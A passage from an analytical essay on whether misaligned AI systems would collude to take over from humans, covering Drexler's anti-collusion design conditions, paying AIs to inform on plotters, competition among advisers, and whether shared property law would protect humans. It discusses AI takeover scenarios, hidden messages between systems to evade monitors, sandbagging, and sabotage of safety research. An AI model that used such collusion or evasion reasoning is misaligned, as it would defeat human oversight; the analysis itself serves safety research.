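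Humans could have AI systems negotiate for them at the same speed, but they would need systems they could trust, and in this scenario they have none. A simpler response is to make A an offer that keeps its value if B finds out, such as a public one. A public offer can't be leaked, but it gives B time to prepare.

Human supervision may not prevent A and B from talking. Ruthenis suggests that they could hide messages in slightly odd wording or programming habits. If humans rewarded another AI system for finding these messages, the first one it found might contain a good argument for joining the plot.

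### Drexler's case for preventing collusion

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that safety researchers had too readily assumed that superintelligent systems would collude. He says people can design groups of AI systems that won't collude, but he doesn't deny that some groups would. Describing one group that would collude therefore doesn't refute him.

He considers systems that answer questions, and lists conditions that make collusion harder:

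- many systems have to take part, and a single defector can ruin the plan;
- the systems have different histories and opposing tasks;
- they can communicate only through a few channels;
- each makes a single decision, with no memory of earlier ones, and can observe little of what the others do;
- they don't share knowledge of the situation they are in.

Drexler thinks good engineering would provide most of these anyway. A company that wants reliable answers might have several different systems propose answers and others check them for faults, all using fixed models that have only the information they need for the task.

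Adding critics makes a plot harder to keep secret if they decide independently. Suppose there are twenty critics, each has a 90% chance of joining a plot, and one honest report would expose it. The plot stays secret only 12% of the time. But if all twenty would make the same choice, it stays secret 90% of the time, the same as with one critic. One commenter raised this problem with copies of a single model. Drexler accepted that designers must sometimes count copies as a single source, and proposed using different systems for different roles. But most large language models learn from much the same text, so different names and tasks may not make them very independent.

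Yudkowsky replied that if twenty systems much smarter than humans can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think humans could make them defect. The systems might find a strategy nobody had thought of. He accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how they would stop someone from building stronger ones six months later. Drexler suggested using the weaker systems at once to plan and build strong defences, so that later systems could scheme but achieve little. Yudkowsky thought it safer to build a system that thinks only about a narrow technical task than to set AI systems to spy on each other, because spies have to learn about minds and deception.

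In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares compare AI systems to warring factions in a city of sociopaths, with a few children officially in charge. The children might stay in power for a while by rewarding informants from a chest of treasure, but only until the sociopaths can take the chest. They also argue that an AI monitor must be clever enough to see through the tricks of the systems it watches, but not clever enough to betray humans itself. If humans want the systems to work out how to align a superintelligence, the systems will be most tempted to collude just before they succeed, because success would end their last chance to get what they want.

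The comparison is strongest when AI systems can already take what humans have. Drexler wants to use the period before that, while humans still decide which systems exist and what each can see. His conditions are unlikely to hold for A and B once they control armies and data centres, since they could communicate freely, remember past dealings and watch each other.

Even in the earlier period, developers would have to take collusion seriously to adopt Drexler's precautions, because a system that remembers its work, knows the wider situation and can talk to other systems over the internet is often more useful than one without these abilities. Another possible precaution is to have a simple, trustworthy program do the final calculation, using shortcuts that AI systems suggest. A bad suggestion would then slow the program down but couldn't make its answer wrong. This leaves very little room for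 collusion, but it works only for problems with answers that a simple program can check.

### When exclusion works

In the opening example, whether B can secure A's cooperation depends on what A could get with human help. B can offer A up to 44% without needing A's trust, because B would gain nothing by breaking the deal later. If the government asks for a tenth of A's winnings, A can get more than 44% by allying with humans only if their help raises its chance of victory above about 61%. If the chance is lower, B can exclude humans by offering A a better deal.

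Above 61%, B has to be able to make a binding commitment. If B can do that, it can always offer more than humans can in this example, because avoiding a war saves a fifth of all resources.

A can accept B's promise without being sure that B will keep it. Suppose B promises 60%. If B then attacks, A can still expect 24% from the war, so A should accept the promise if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below about 27%. B could promise more, but it would then gain more by breaking its word, so the value of a generous offer depends on how strongly B is bound to keep it.

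For a plan to leave humans out to work, every AI system that could ruin it must also join it or fail to notice it. This is easier with two systems than with twenty independent ones, and easiest with twenty copies of one system. Humans must also be unable to use the systems' verification methods, or have too little to offer even if they can.

Two AI systems don't need to trust each other to reach a settlement that leaves humans out if, for example, they are equally strong or a third AI system keeps them in balance. Mistrust among AI systems protects humans only when removing humans would leave one system unable to defend itself against another.

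## Paying AI systems to inform on each other

If two AI systems plot against humans, either can ruin the plot by reporting it in time. In July 2025, Tom Davidson, the takeoff researcher mentioned earlier, and Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, disagreed about how much humans can expect this to help. They were commenting on Kokotajlo's post about Buterin's essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which argued that humans could defend themselves against hostile AI better than Kokotajlo's scenario assumed.

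Finnveden expected that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would overthrow humanity together and share what they took. Davidson asked in reply why they would collude with each other and not with some human group.

### Whose promises are easier to trust

Davidson thought humans had an advantage in making deals, even over a superintelligence, because they can make offers openly and back them with courts they intend to keep using. Plotters can't ask the courts they are trying to overthrow to enforce a promise, and each knows that its partners will lie and break the law to gain power. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after they win, and to countries where one coup follows another.

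Finnveden favoured offering deals but didn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He expected the systems to arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after a takeover, so they wouldn't have to rely on promises. The earlier coalition model supports him when three AI systems are close in strength, because they can keep each other in balance without humans. It supports Davidson when there are only two and one is stronger, because nothing protects the weaker one once humans are gone.

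Humans might also fail to make a good offer. Even if a large and credible offer would prevent a takeover, Finnveden thought it less than 50% likely that humans would make one. AI systems might mishandle their own deals too, but he expected developers to keep making them smarter until they no longer did. Davidson accepted that superintelligent systems would eventually become competent at making deals and that humans might not, but he pointed out that a few people could make an offer without all of humanity agreeing. Finnveden replied that a few people would find it hard to give an AI system legal rights that others were unlikely to take back, or weapons to punish a broken promise.

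Better ways of making binding promises wouldn't necessarily favour humans. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the ability to make credible commitments as "dual-use", because it supports extortion as well as cooperation. If A could prove to humans that it would keep a bargain, B might be able to prove to A that it would take revenge if A informed on it.

### What one system would choose

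Suppose four AI systems plan to take over and divide all resources equally, with an even chance of success. Each can expect 12.5% of the resources. Humans offer 1% to a system that exposes the plot. One of the systems, A, is 90% confident that they will pay, so informing is worth 0.9% to A.

If A values resources in proportion to their amount, it joins the plot, since 12.5 is far more than 0.9. If 0.1% is enough to give A everything it wants, either payment would satisfy it, so it informs, because a 0.9 chance of being paid is better than a 0.5 chance. Finnveden agreed with Davidson that such a system would be much easier to win over, and said his doubts were about systems that are hungry for resources.

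Mistrust among the plotters barely affects a hungry system's choice. A would prefer 0.9% only if it thought its partners were less than about 7% likely to give it its share. Humans would have more effect by raising their offer to about 14%, which A would value at slightly more than 12.5%. Humans would still benefit, because they would keep 86% of everything instead of having an even chance of losing it all.

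The other plotters could respond by promising A a larger share, but they have to keep all four systems in the plot, while humans need only one to inform. The plot is worth 50% of resources on average, so however the plotters divide it, at least one can expect no more than 12.5%, and humans can make their offer to that one. With twenty plotters and the same odds, at least one can expect no more than 2.5%, so an offer of 2.8% is enough.

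*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* considers how far such a bidding war could go. Humans would never pay more than the help was worth to them, so a system that could raise their chance of winning by one percentage point would get at most 1% of the future. In the example with four plotters, the informer raises that chance from 50% to nearly 100%, so humans could reasonably pay up to half. There is therefore a bargain that benefits both sides even if the system wants a large share of resources. But Finnveden is probably right that humans would struggle to credibly promise a seventh of all future resources.

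Often a single system can only make a takeover slightly more or less likely. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* gives a condition for this case. A cooperates with humans if

(value of human payment) × (chance that humans win) > (value of AI takeover − value of human payment) × (how much A's defection lowers that chance)

For example, suppose A values the payment at 10 and a takeover by other systems at 50. Humans have a 62% chance of winning if A cooperates with them and a 60% chance if it defects. The left side is 6 and the right side is 0.8, so A cooperates. If the other AI systems also promise to reward A for helping them, the right side grows by the value of that reward times the chance that humans lose. A reward worth 20 adds 8, and A defects. When A's help makes little difference to who wins, its decision may depend mostly on whether it believes the other systems' promise.

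Like CoCo-Q in the earlier example, a human-level system would have trouble believing such a promise from AI systems that don't exist yet, but it can see how humans treat other systems. However, two systems above human level that could take over together may be able to verify each other's promises. Buck Shlegeris, who helped write Redwood Research's proposal for deals, similarly expects in *Linkpost* (2025) that systems powerful enough to take over will refuse deals, while weaker ones may have no better option. Even the system that wants only 0.1% would join the plot if the plot's chance of success were above 90%.

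### Whether humans would pay

A has good reasons to doubt a human offer. Researchers often test AI systems in invented situations without telling them, so an offer of payment could be another test. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says developers have a particular incentive to trick AI systems into revealing that they are misaligned. Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that companies mark real offers with a tag that they never use falsely, and compensate systems they have deceived in safety tests. Companies would have to give up some tests, since many depend on deception.

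The people who make the offer may also lack the authority to honor it. No AI company can commit humanity's distant future, and *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that an outside group such as Redwood couldn't make some deals without the developer's help. A commenter there expected governments to strongly disapprove of private individuals who negotiated with misaligned systems. Another commenter, on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, worried that AI systems would trust humans less if companies made long-term promises they couldn't guarantee.

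*Let's compensate misaligned AIs* suggests setting money aside, putting promises in writing where AI systems will find them, and paying early informers promptly so that later ones can see a record of payment. It argues that humans could easily afford the larger payments once they were safe and much richer, and that many of the people who made the promises would still be alive. But those people would no longer need the informer, so their promise has the same weakness as A's promise to keep humans after B's defeat, though humans may have moral reasons to honor theirs.

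The *Taxonomy* recommends avoiding part of this problem by choosing deals that both sides can complete soon. For example, A could hand over evidence that humans can check and pay for immediately. Legal rights could make payment easier to enforce. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that AI systems holding assets through companies would have their own reason to stop rogue systems.

An AI system that wants very little would be easy to reward for helping, but its developer may have a moral duty to give it what it wants whether or not it helps. Once the system has what it wants, a reward can no longer influence it.

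### When one informer is enough

As with the twenty critics in the previous section, twenty plotters who each have a 10% chance of informing would produce at least one report 88% of the time if they decide independently, but only 10% of the time if they are copies that decide alike. With five different models and four copies of each, the figure would be 41%.

Each system's best choice also depends on how likely it thinks the others are to inform. Suppose the twenty systems have an even chance of taking over if nobody reports them, and would divide everything equally. If A expects the others to keep quiet, its expected share from the plot is 2.5%, which is better than a human offer worth 0.9%. If A thinks each of the others has a 10% chance of informing, the chance that all nineteen stay silent is only 13.5%, and A's expected share falls to 0.34%. Even a resource-hungry system then prefers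 to inform. So humans may not have to outbid the plot if they can make each member expect another to inform. The reverse can also happen, because members who expect silence have more reason to stay silent themselves.

As misalignment spreads, there may be fewer systems willing to inform. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a population in which misaligned systems leave nothing for humans and therefore keep more to grow with. They spread if

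σ*q* < *x*

where *x* is the share that the other systems give up for humans, *q* is the chance of detecting a misaligned system, and σ is the fraction of its resources that it then loses. If only aligned systems report misaligned ones, *q* falls as misalignment spreads. With *x* at 10%, σ at 50% and *q* starting at 80%, the tipping point comes when three-quarters of the population is misaligned. Below it the misaligned systems die out, and above it they take over.

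Payment could remove the tipping point by giving misaligned systems a reason to report each other. In this example, if they reported each other half as often as aligned systems report them, *q* would never fall below 40%. A misaligned system would then lose at least 20% of its resources on average, twice what it would gain by giving humans nothing.

### False accusations

A could also accuse B falsely, to collect a reward or get rid of a rival. Suppose 10% of systems are plotting, and informers accuse 80% of the plotters and 30% of the innocent. Among 1,000 systems, they accuse 80 of the 100 plotters and 270 of the 900 innocent ones. Only 80 of the 350 accusations, about 23%, are right. If humans shut down every accused system, they would shut down more than three innocent systems for each plotter.

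Catching more plotters hardly makes accusations more reliable. Even if informers accused every plotter, only 27% of accusations would be right. If they instead accused just 3% of innocent systems, 75% would be right. A second independent accuser also helps, since a system accused by both is guilty 44% of the time, but a copy of the first accuser adds nothing.

Humans could pay only for accusations that turn out to be right and fine the accuser for the others. If the fine is four times the reward, system A should accuse system B only if it is more than 80% sure that the accusation is right. However, a fine works only if A has something to lose, so it would do little to deter a system that expects its developer to delete it next month.

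*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) studies a more ambitious approach called peer discipline, which combines rewards with what AI systems believe about each other. It is similar to offering bets that appeal only to a system with a particular belief about the others. If the systems have different beliefs about each other and rewards are unlimited, humans can bring about any outcome they choose. The paper assumes rewards are free because a designer can increase a reward without spending money. That makes sense for a system that wants reward for its own sake, but not for one that wants half the world's data centres. The result also doesn't cover copies with the same beliefs.

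Training can't replace payment, because systems rewarded during training for saying they were misaligned would learn to say so whether or not it was true. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* therefore relies on offering systems something they already want.

### What humans could judge for themselves

Finnveden thought that once AI systems were capable enough, humans would probably be unable to settle arguments about which systems were misaligned, or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge. He doubted that humans could rely on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. A system may know things that humans can't check. It may also make an argument so long and tangled that even an honest opponent can't show the judge where the mistake is.

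Davidson replied that some evidence of a plot might be both strong and easy to understand. His examples were a system's attempt to copy itself out of its developer's computers, and experiments showing that a system knew the right answer but withheld it. He admitted that plotters might choose only plans too complicated for an informer to explain. But giving up simpler plans could make a takeover harder.

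Humans are in the best position when the informer only has to tell them where to look. The *Taxonomy* gives the example of a retired system that, in return for resources later, goes through its old work and points out where its copies secretly sabotaged safety research. People might never find the sabotage in millions of lines of code, but could recognise it if shown the right ten lines. A system that has hidden its abilities can also prove this by solving a problem it had claimed was too hard. A promise not to join a future takeover is much harder to check, and according to the *Taxonomy*, people underestimate this problem.

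An accusation about intentions is harder to judge. If A tells humans that B's design for a power station will help B seize control in ten years, the humans may have to trust A's analysis as much as they previously trusted B's. A could instead predict, for example, that B will ask for control of a certain substation in March. If B does, humans have some reason to believe A without understanding the design, though B could have an innocent reason for asking.

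Even good evidence is useless if nobody acts on it. Kokotajlo expected some employees of an AI company to conclude that its systems were evil but fail to persuade enough colleagues. Others would think the systems were behaving reasonably, if not quite as they would like. He compared this to public worries about the power of OpenAI, which have not produced a consensus on what the company should do differently. Finnveden thought the comparison failed if the whole company distrusted its systems, because the company could then put far more pressure on them than a few campaigners can put on OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this, but said he had been imagining a company where a few staff were suspicious and the leaders trusted the AI. An informer's best evidence may therefore be something that convinces the leaders, even if researchers learn little from it.

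### Competition among misaligned advisers

AI systems might reveal the truth even without payment if they compete to influence human decisions. Collina, Goel and colleagues proved a version of this in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025). In their model, a user must choose an action without knowing the true state of the world, and gets advice from several AI providers whose goals differ from hers. Each provider commits in advance to a rule for how its system will converse, and the user knows these rules.

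The main assumption is that some weighted mixture of the providers' goals comes close to the user's goal. In the paper's example, every medical AI has the goal of helping patients recover but is also biased towards one company's drugs. If each company has its own AI, the biases cancel out, and the average of the AIs' goals matches what the doctor wants.

If the user tests the providers and then uses only the best one, she gets almost as much in any equilibrium as she would from a perfectly aligned provider. Her loss is at most 2ε on a scale from 0 to 1, where ε is the largest gap between the mixture of the providers' goals and her own goal. Suppose she lost more than that. Any provider could then get her to choose it by adopting the rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use. In equilibrium no provider gains by changing its rule alone, so the present outcome must serve each provider's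 goal at least as well as the aligned outcome would. The present outcome must then also score at least as high on the mixture. But the mixture is within ε of her goal, so an outcome more than 2ε worse for her would score lower on it, which is a contradiction.

They proved similar results for a user who consults all the providers, under further assumptions, such as that a perfectly aligned adviser could lead her to the best action. These results also depend on the providers competing. In one example, a prosecutor always wants a conviction, a defence lawyer always wants an acquittal, and their goals add up to the judge's. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing and the defence lawyer reveals only part of the truth, so the judge scores 5/3 on average, compared with 2 if she had full information.

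To test the assumption about goals, Collina and colleagues wrote 100 variations of a prompt asking a language model to rate moral choices, and 100 more asking it to rate films. The best weighted mixture had about 52% less error than the best single variation for the moral choices and 71% less for the films. A simple average did much worse than the mixture. They also computed equilibria for small games with up to six providers, and the user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees. But the variations were all attempts at the same target, so this is weak evidence about AI systems with different goals.

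The theorem doesn't show that competition would stop a takeover. A wants mathematical proofs and B wants a large trading balance, and no mixture of those goals includes human survival. More systems would help if their errors were independent and centred on what humans want. Even then, it would take about 1,660 systems to keep ε below 0.05 with 95% confidence for a decision with ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, according to the formula that Collina and colleagues give for a simple average. Errors that the systems share wouldn't cancel out.

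Collusion is also largely outside the model, because an equilibrium only rules out gains that a provider could make by changing strategy alone. The assumption about goals gives some protection. When the mixture of providers' goals matches the user's goal exactly, any change that hurts her must also hurt some provider. But the other providers could promise that provider a share of what they later took from humans, and the model doesn't include such payments. The AI systems in the model can also only talk, while the user takes every action. Collina and colleagues call their analysis "highly stylized" and note that it assumes users draw the right conclusions from what they hear.

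### Proposals and trials

*Let's compensate misaligned AIs* proposes an amnesty for systems that admit they are misaligned. They would immediately get a safe reward, such as computing time in a secure environment or money for a cause they favour, and a larger one once humans could check who had cooperated. A commenter on Redwood Research's proposal suggested paying something for the admission and more for compelling evidence. Another suggested letting a system consider the offer in private, because it might not dare to think about confessing if humans could read its reasoning.

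Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's older models, would stop lying to experimenters in exchange for a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do. Some offers also included up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Transformer reports that the model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. Offering money had no more effect than offering a chance to take objections directly to Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models. The trial shows that an offer can change a model's behaviour, but the model wasn't informing on another system or giving up a share in a plot. "How present AI systems treat other AI systems" covers experiments on reporting.

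Payment could also encourage the scheming it is meant to expose. If humans pay $5,000 for each proof of past scheming, a system could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it later. Humans could limit this by paying only for acts committed before they announced the offer, but they would then have nothing to offer a system that joined a plot afterwards. Salib raises a different problem, that a system that confesses gives its developer a reason to modify it or keep it out of use. An offer therefore has to cover how the informer will be treated, as well as the payment.

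The *Taxonomy* warns that deals could be useful for only a short time. Early on, developers may control their systems so well that they don't need to pay them. If progress is very fast, the next system may be so capable that nothing developers can credibly offer would satisfy it.

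## Law among AI systems as protection for humans

An informer helps only people who can judge its report and pay for it. Some writers think humans could be safe if AI systems that fear theft by each other keep a common law that also covers humans. On this view, humans would not need an army, useful skills, or the ability to judge and pay for reports.

### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson made this case in "Prefer Law To Values", an October 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was responding to a workshop where most of the experts agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. He argued that they would want a place where they could prosper without fearing theft or violence, and would hardly choose it by how the locals answered a survey about values. Retirees would care less about whether the locals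 wanted their skills, but would still want protection from thieves.

He thinks life among vastly more capable robots would be like that retirement. Humans would have little to sell, so they would mostly need the robots to respect their property. He thinks human savings could buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans.

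Readers objected that the robots would exterminate everyone. Hanson answered the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, quoting his 1994 essay about uploads (human minds copied into computers). He wrote that short people could revolt tonight and kill all the tall people, but they know that blond people might be the victims next week, and some of their best friends are tall. Everyone else could likewise rob today's retirees, but Hanson argues that the first robbery would be hard to organise, so the victims would have to own a lot to make it worthwhile. It would also make the next robbery easier to organise, which gives everyone else something to fear. A well-integrated group would be even harder to rob, because it would hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest a different victim.

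Retirees are weak evidence for this, since most people care about their parents and expect to grow old themselves.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that a powerful AI system with the wrong values would bring disaster. Hanson lists three reasons to fear foreigners: an inherited fear of strangers, the prospect that richer people will outbid us for scarce things such as sea views, and war or theft. He thinks differences in values matter mainly for the first, and that contracts and treaties already let people live with strangers. He argues that people worry about robots' values at the expense of better ways to keep the peace, not that those values make no difference.

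Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023) quotes a later version of the argument, in which many organisations supply competing AI systems, and law and competition push the suppliers to make those systems behave lawfully. This version describes a period when AI companies still need human customers. The 2009 argument is more ambitious because it has to hold after humans have nothing left to sell.

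### Law as a promise to take sides

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, at first thought law would protect humans only while AI was about as capable as they were. She partly changed her mind and worked out why Hanson might be right.

She starts with a calculation that seems to doom humans, though it covers only one AI system and one person and leaves out what all the others would do. A powerful AI system gains by taking a person's property if the property is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the person might produce with it. Once AI labour is cheap enough, this is true of almost everyone.

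In a large group without law, where nobody is stronger than the rest combined, the strongest coalition robs whomever it likes. The fighting makes the group as a whole poorer, but whoever is strongest at the moment gains by continuing. Grace sees law as a way out of this. Members who together hold most of the power promise in advance to side with the victim of any attack, so a strong thief faces a much stronger group, however weak the victim is.

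Humans would be safe under such a law for as long as the majority kept its promise. Grace gives two reasons why it might.

A new majority is hard to recruit in secret. A plotter who wants to rob humans has to persuade the holders of more than half the power to change sides at about the same time. Until then, anyone who joins risks punishment, and so does anyone who hears of the plot and fails to report it. If each recruit has an independent 1% chance of reporting the plot, a plot that needs three recruits has a 97% chance of staying secret, and one that needs 300 has a 5% chance. The law therefore protects humans much less if a few systems hold most of the power, or if the 300 recruits are copies that make the same decisions.

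The other is the fear of becoming the next victim. Even if a majority could rob a helpless minority at no risk, its members would then belong to a smaller group that had already done this once. Each would have more reason to expect the others to do it again, and couldn't be sure of being on the winning side. Any members who were confident of their place would still have to find enough partners.

### Which reasons depend on human traits

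Neither reason requires anyone to be kind. But peace among people today could still depend on traits that AI systems lack, and Grace considers two, compassion and conformity.

She suspects that most people would refuse to rob a powerless minority even if they were certain that everything would go back to normal afterwards. The safety of left-handed people is therefore weak evidence of what law can do by itself. The behavior of sociopaths is also inconclusive, because they live among people who do care and would probably behave differently in a society of sociopaths.

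Better evidence comes from groups that many people would happily rob, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. Grace thinks these groups usually fare much better than they would without law, though others have often treated them terribly. She says she hadn't looked into this extensively, and it is the weakest step in her analysis. The step is important because humans among indifferent AI systems would be in a similar position.

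Conformity could help or harm humans, because it tends to preserve whatever arrangement exists but makes the remaining members switch sides faster once enough others have.

Respect for property doesn't seem to be a human instinct. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who found that hunter-gatherers used ridicule, ostracism and occasionally murder to make skilled hunters share their kills. If people adopted strong property rights later because they were useful, AI systems without human instincts could keep those rights for the same reason. But the hunter-gatherers' own rules also worked for them, and gave little protection to anyone who owned more than the others. AI systems could likewise settle on rules that suit them and don't protect human savings.

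### How much fear is enough

Suppose that AI system A would gain 1 by joining in a seizure of human property, and would lose 50 if other systems later did the same to it. It abstains if

(rise in A's risk of becoming a victim) × 50 > 1

so a rise of more than 2% is enough to stop it. If every AI system sees the line between humans and AI systems as a natural stopping point, a seizure reveals little about what will happen to A. With a rise of only 0.5%, A's expected loss is 0.25, and it seizes the property.

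The 2% threshold depends on how rich humans are. If the AI systems divide human property in proportion to what each already owns, the threshold is roughly human wealth divided by AI wealth. If AI wealth grows tenfold and human wealth stays the same, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and a rise of 0.5% is enough to make A abstain. So humans become safer as their share of the world's wealth shrinks. If humans owned nine times as much as all AI systems together, A could make itself ten times richer, and would abstain only if it expected a 90% chance of losing everything.

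Hanson's book *The Age of Em* imagines a world in which emulated human minds, or ems, do the work and humans live on their investments. Econlib (2016) objected to Hanson's description of these humans as "marginalized" and compared them to hypothetical foragers and subsistence farmers who owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. A group that owned so much and did no work would be a very tempting target, which is a problem for Hanson's scenario.

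Assadi describes another loss, which A would suffer even if nobody attacked it. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize the property of Alaskans, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. They could change the constitution and would easily win a war. But some 340 million people would each get less than $3,000 and would have to wonder whether their own homes and businesses were safe, so they might work and invest less. If a seizure of human property had the same effect on AI systems, A would lose customers and suppliers.

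The comparison with Alaska depends on the groups being alike. Daniel Filan, the interviewer in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), pointed out that other Americans would worry because they are much like Alaskans. AI systems might not see themselves as similar to humans who produce nothing, and would lose no production if those humans stopped investing.

Older and weaker AI systems would also have more to fear than others, because their position would be closer to that of humans. In this invented example, each system would gain 1 from a seizure and lose 50 if it later became a victim.

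| AI systems | Share of power | Rise in risk | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 55% | 0.5% | 0.25 | Seize |
| Older | 30% | 3% | 1.5 | Abstain |
| Oldest | 15% | 10% | 5 | Abstain |

The newest systems can go ahead without partners because they hold a majority of the power, say 55%. Grace argues that confident members must still find partners, but that need would protect humans only if the newest systems held a minority of the power, say 45%.

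Assadi answered that in this case the older systems might go on strike, or demand more pay because they no longer felt secure. If one of the newest systems bought work worth 20 a year from them, a 5% price rise would cancel its gain of 1 within a year. Filan replied that the newest systems could kill the older ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought the victims might destroy the computers first. He also expected small models to suit simple, repetitive work, so the newest systems would end up having to build more small models. This protects humans while the strongest systems still need weaker ones, but not if they can cheaply do everything themselves.

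### Property rights for AI systems only

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the whole approach in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (If Anyone Builds It). They doubt there will be a society of AI systems, since one system might win outright or several might build a joint successor. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, considers a sudden takeoff much less likely than they do. He puts the chance that AI research will set off an explosive improvement in software at 5–10%. He accepts that property rights would not protect humans against a single system that needed nobody else.

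Even if AI systems form a society, Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for it to protect human property. Two systems can agree to leave each other's possessions alone without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. One system also wouldn't distrust the other for robbing humans, just as a man's neighbours don't conclude that he is a thief when he takes eggs from a hen in his barn. AI systems might also be able to inspect each other's minds, in which case they wouldn't need to judge a partner's honesty by how it treats humans.

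In the calculation above, the egg collector's neighbours see almost no rise in their own risk. The example shows that people can respect each other's property for thousands of years without extending the same respect to another species. It is less clear that AI systems would exclude humans in the same way. Farmers do not expect to end up in the position of hens, but an AI system may well expect to become obsolete, as humans did. Humans, unlike hens, also sell property. If A bought its data centre from a human company, a ruling that humans had never owned anything would cast doubt on A's own title. The AI systems could agree to recognise all past sales, but they would have to settle that among themselves.

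Assadi relies on this shared history. A man who sells ice cream on the beach couldn't explain Amazon's contracts or software, yet Amazon doesn't take his stock, because he and Amazon belong to the same system of property. Assadi, following Grace, thinks the main reason humans don't trade with ants is that nobody can explain an offer to an ant. If people could, they might pay ants to clean pipes.

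Filan answered that people kill pigs even though a pig can understand something like "don't kill me", and that people aren't deterred by the thought that AI systems might one day treat them the same way. Assadi replied that animals don't respect such a rule themselves. Assadi added that most people have never thought about being overtaken by AI, while AI systems will know from the beginning that better ones will follow. Filan noted that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians, though they have had plenty of time to think about being overtaken. This is weak evidence that knowing about one's successors doesn't produce much restraint.

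The other example from Yudkowsky and Soares is a city whose laws put mice in charge. The mice make decisions by running across a board marked with options, and people must use most of the city's property for the benefit of the mice. Nobody could predict when the people would revolt, but they would surely end up with almost all the power. This is a convincing objection to a future in which humans own nearly everything and give orders to superhuman systems. Hanson's retirees wouldn't govern anyone, and if they owned only a small share of the world's wealth, the AI systems would gain little by robbing them. The mouse example is therefore weaker against his version, but the hen example applies to small owners as much as to large ones.

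### Blurring the dividing line

Grace had already identified an obvious line between AI systems and humans as the main danger, which undermines both of her reasons for expecting the law to last. If the line is obvious, a system that proposes robbing humans can expect the other AI systems to support it, so it hardly needs to recruit them in secret. Afterwards, the robbery looks like a special case, and the robbers have little reason to fear that they will be next.

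Her remedy is to have many different kinds of robots and human–robot mixtures, with friendship and trade between them, and to avoid separate laws for different groups. Hanson similarly recommends that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both.

Humans can own AI systems today, and shared laws would remove that division between the two groups. The contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems would be a large step in this direction. But Salib and Goldstein would also keep limits on AI privacy and copying, which may be worth having but would remind every AI system which group it belonged to.

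A shared law could also ruin humans even if it applied equally to everyone. In an online discussion of Assadi's argument, one commenter imagined that AI voters would tax land so heavily that he couldn't keep a flat with room for several hundred server racks. Another replied that stronger systems could later do the same to those voters. That prospect would deter systems that expected to use land inefficiently one day, but the most productive ones might see no danger in the tax. Hanson recognised a version of this problem in 2009, when he wrote that people in a democracy might worry about newcomers who could vote to overturn the law.

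Owning shares in the same companies as AI systems seems to protect humans less than one might expect. Destroying a shared company would hurt both groups, but AI systems could cancel the humans' shares without damaging the company, because the share register records who owns what. If humans own 20% of the shares and AI systems own the rest, cancelling the humans' shares makes each AI system's stake a quarter larger and leaves the data centres running. Humans would be better protected if they owed AI systems a lot of money that only living, working people could repay.

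Firms that employ both humans and AI systems would protect humans more, at least for a time. Human employees could hear about a plot against humans from their AI colleagues, who would lose partners they relied on if it succeeded. Assadi expects a long period of such cooperation, since AI systems are already far better than people at some tasks and still worse at others. But firms lay off employees they no longer need, so humans could end up in a separate group without anyone having planned it.

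In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson says that all humans would have to retire quickly and that ems would gather in a few very dense cities, leaving the rest of the Earth to humans "at least for a while". Yet in 1994 he had warned that violence is more common between groups that live apart. Ems might spare humans out of fellow feeling because they are copies of people, but misaligned AI systems may lack that feeling.

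Filan argued that even if AI systems and humans differed only by degrees, there would be another obvious place to draw the line, between those who do useful work and those who don't. Assadi replied that today's useful systems will be useless later and will still own property, so they wouldn't want to set that precedent. This works only if they expect to become obsolete and care enough about what happens then. Suppose an AI system expects to be obsolete in thirty years. Robbing humans now would gain it 1 but add ten percentage points to its chance of losing 50 when it is obsolete. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, the added risk is equivalent to losing about 1.2 today, so it doesn't rob them. At 10% a year, the equivalent loss is only about 0.3, so it does. An AI system that expected endless upgrades would have even less to fear. Assadi asked why humans couldn't have upgrades too, but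 Filan expected AI systems to be easier to improve because their makers can design them for it.

Having many kinds of AI system also creates more potential thieves. Filan worried that each system might have a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, and that the first seizure would leave the others with less reason to hold back. If a hundred systems decided independently, the chance of at least one attempt would be 39%. Assadi thought other AI systems might stop the thief to protect the system of property as a whole. They would have to act while the theft was still small and before it led many of them to conclude that human property was free to take.

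## Weaker parties between stronger rivals in history and nature

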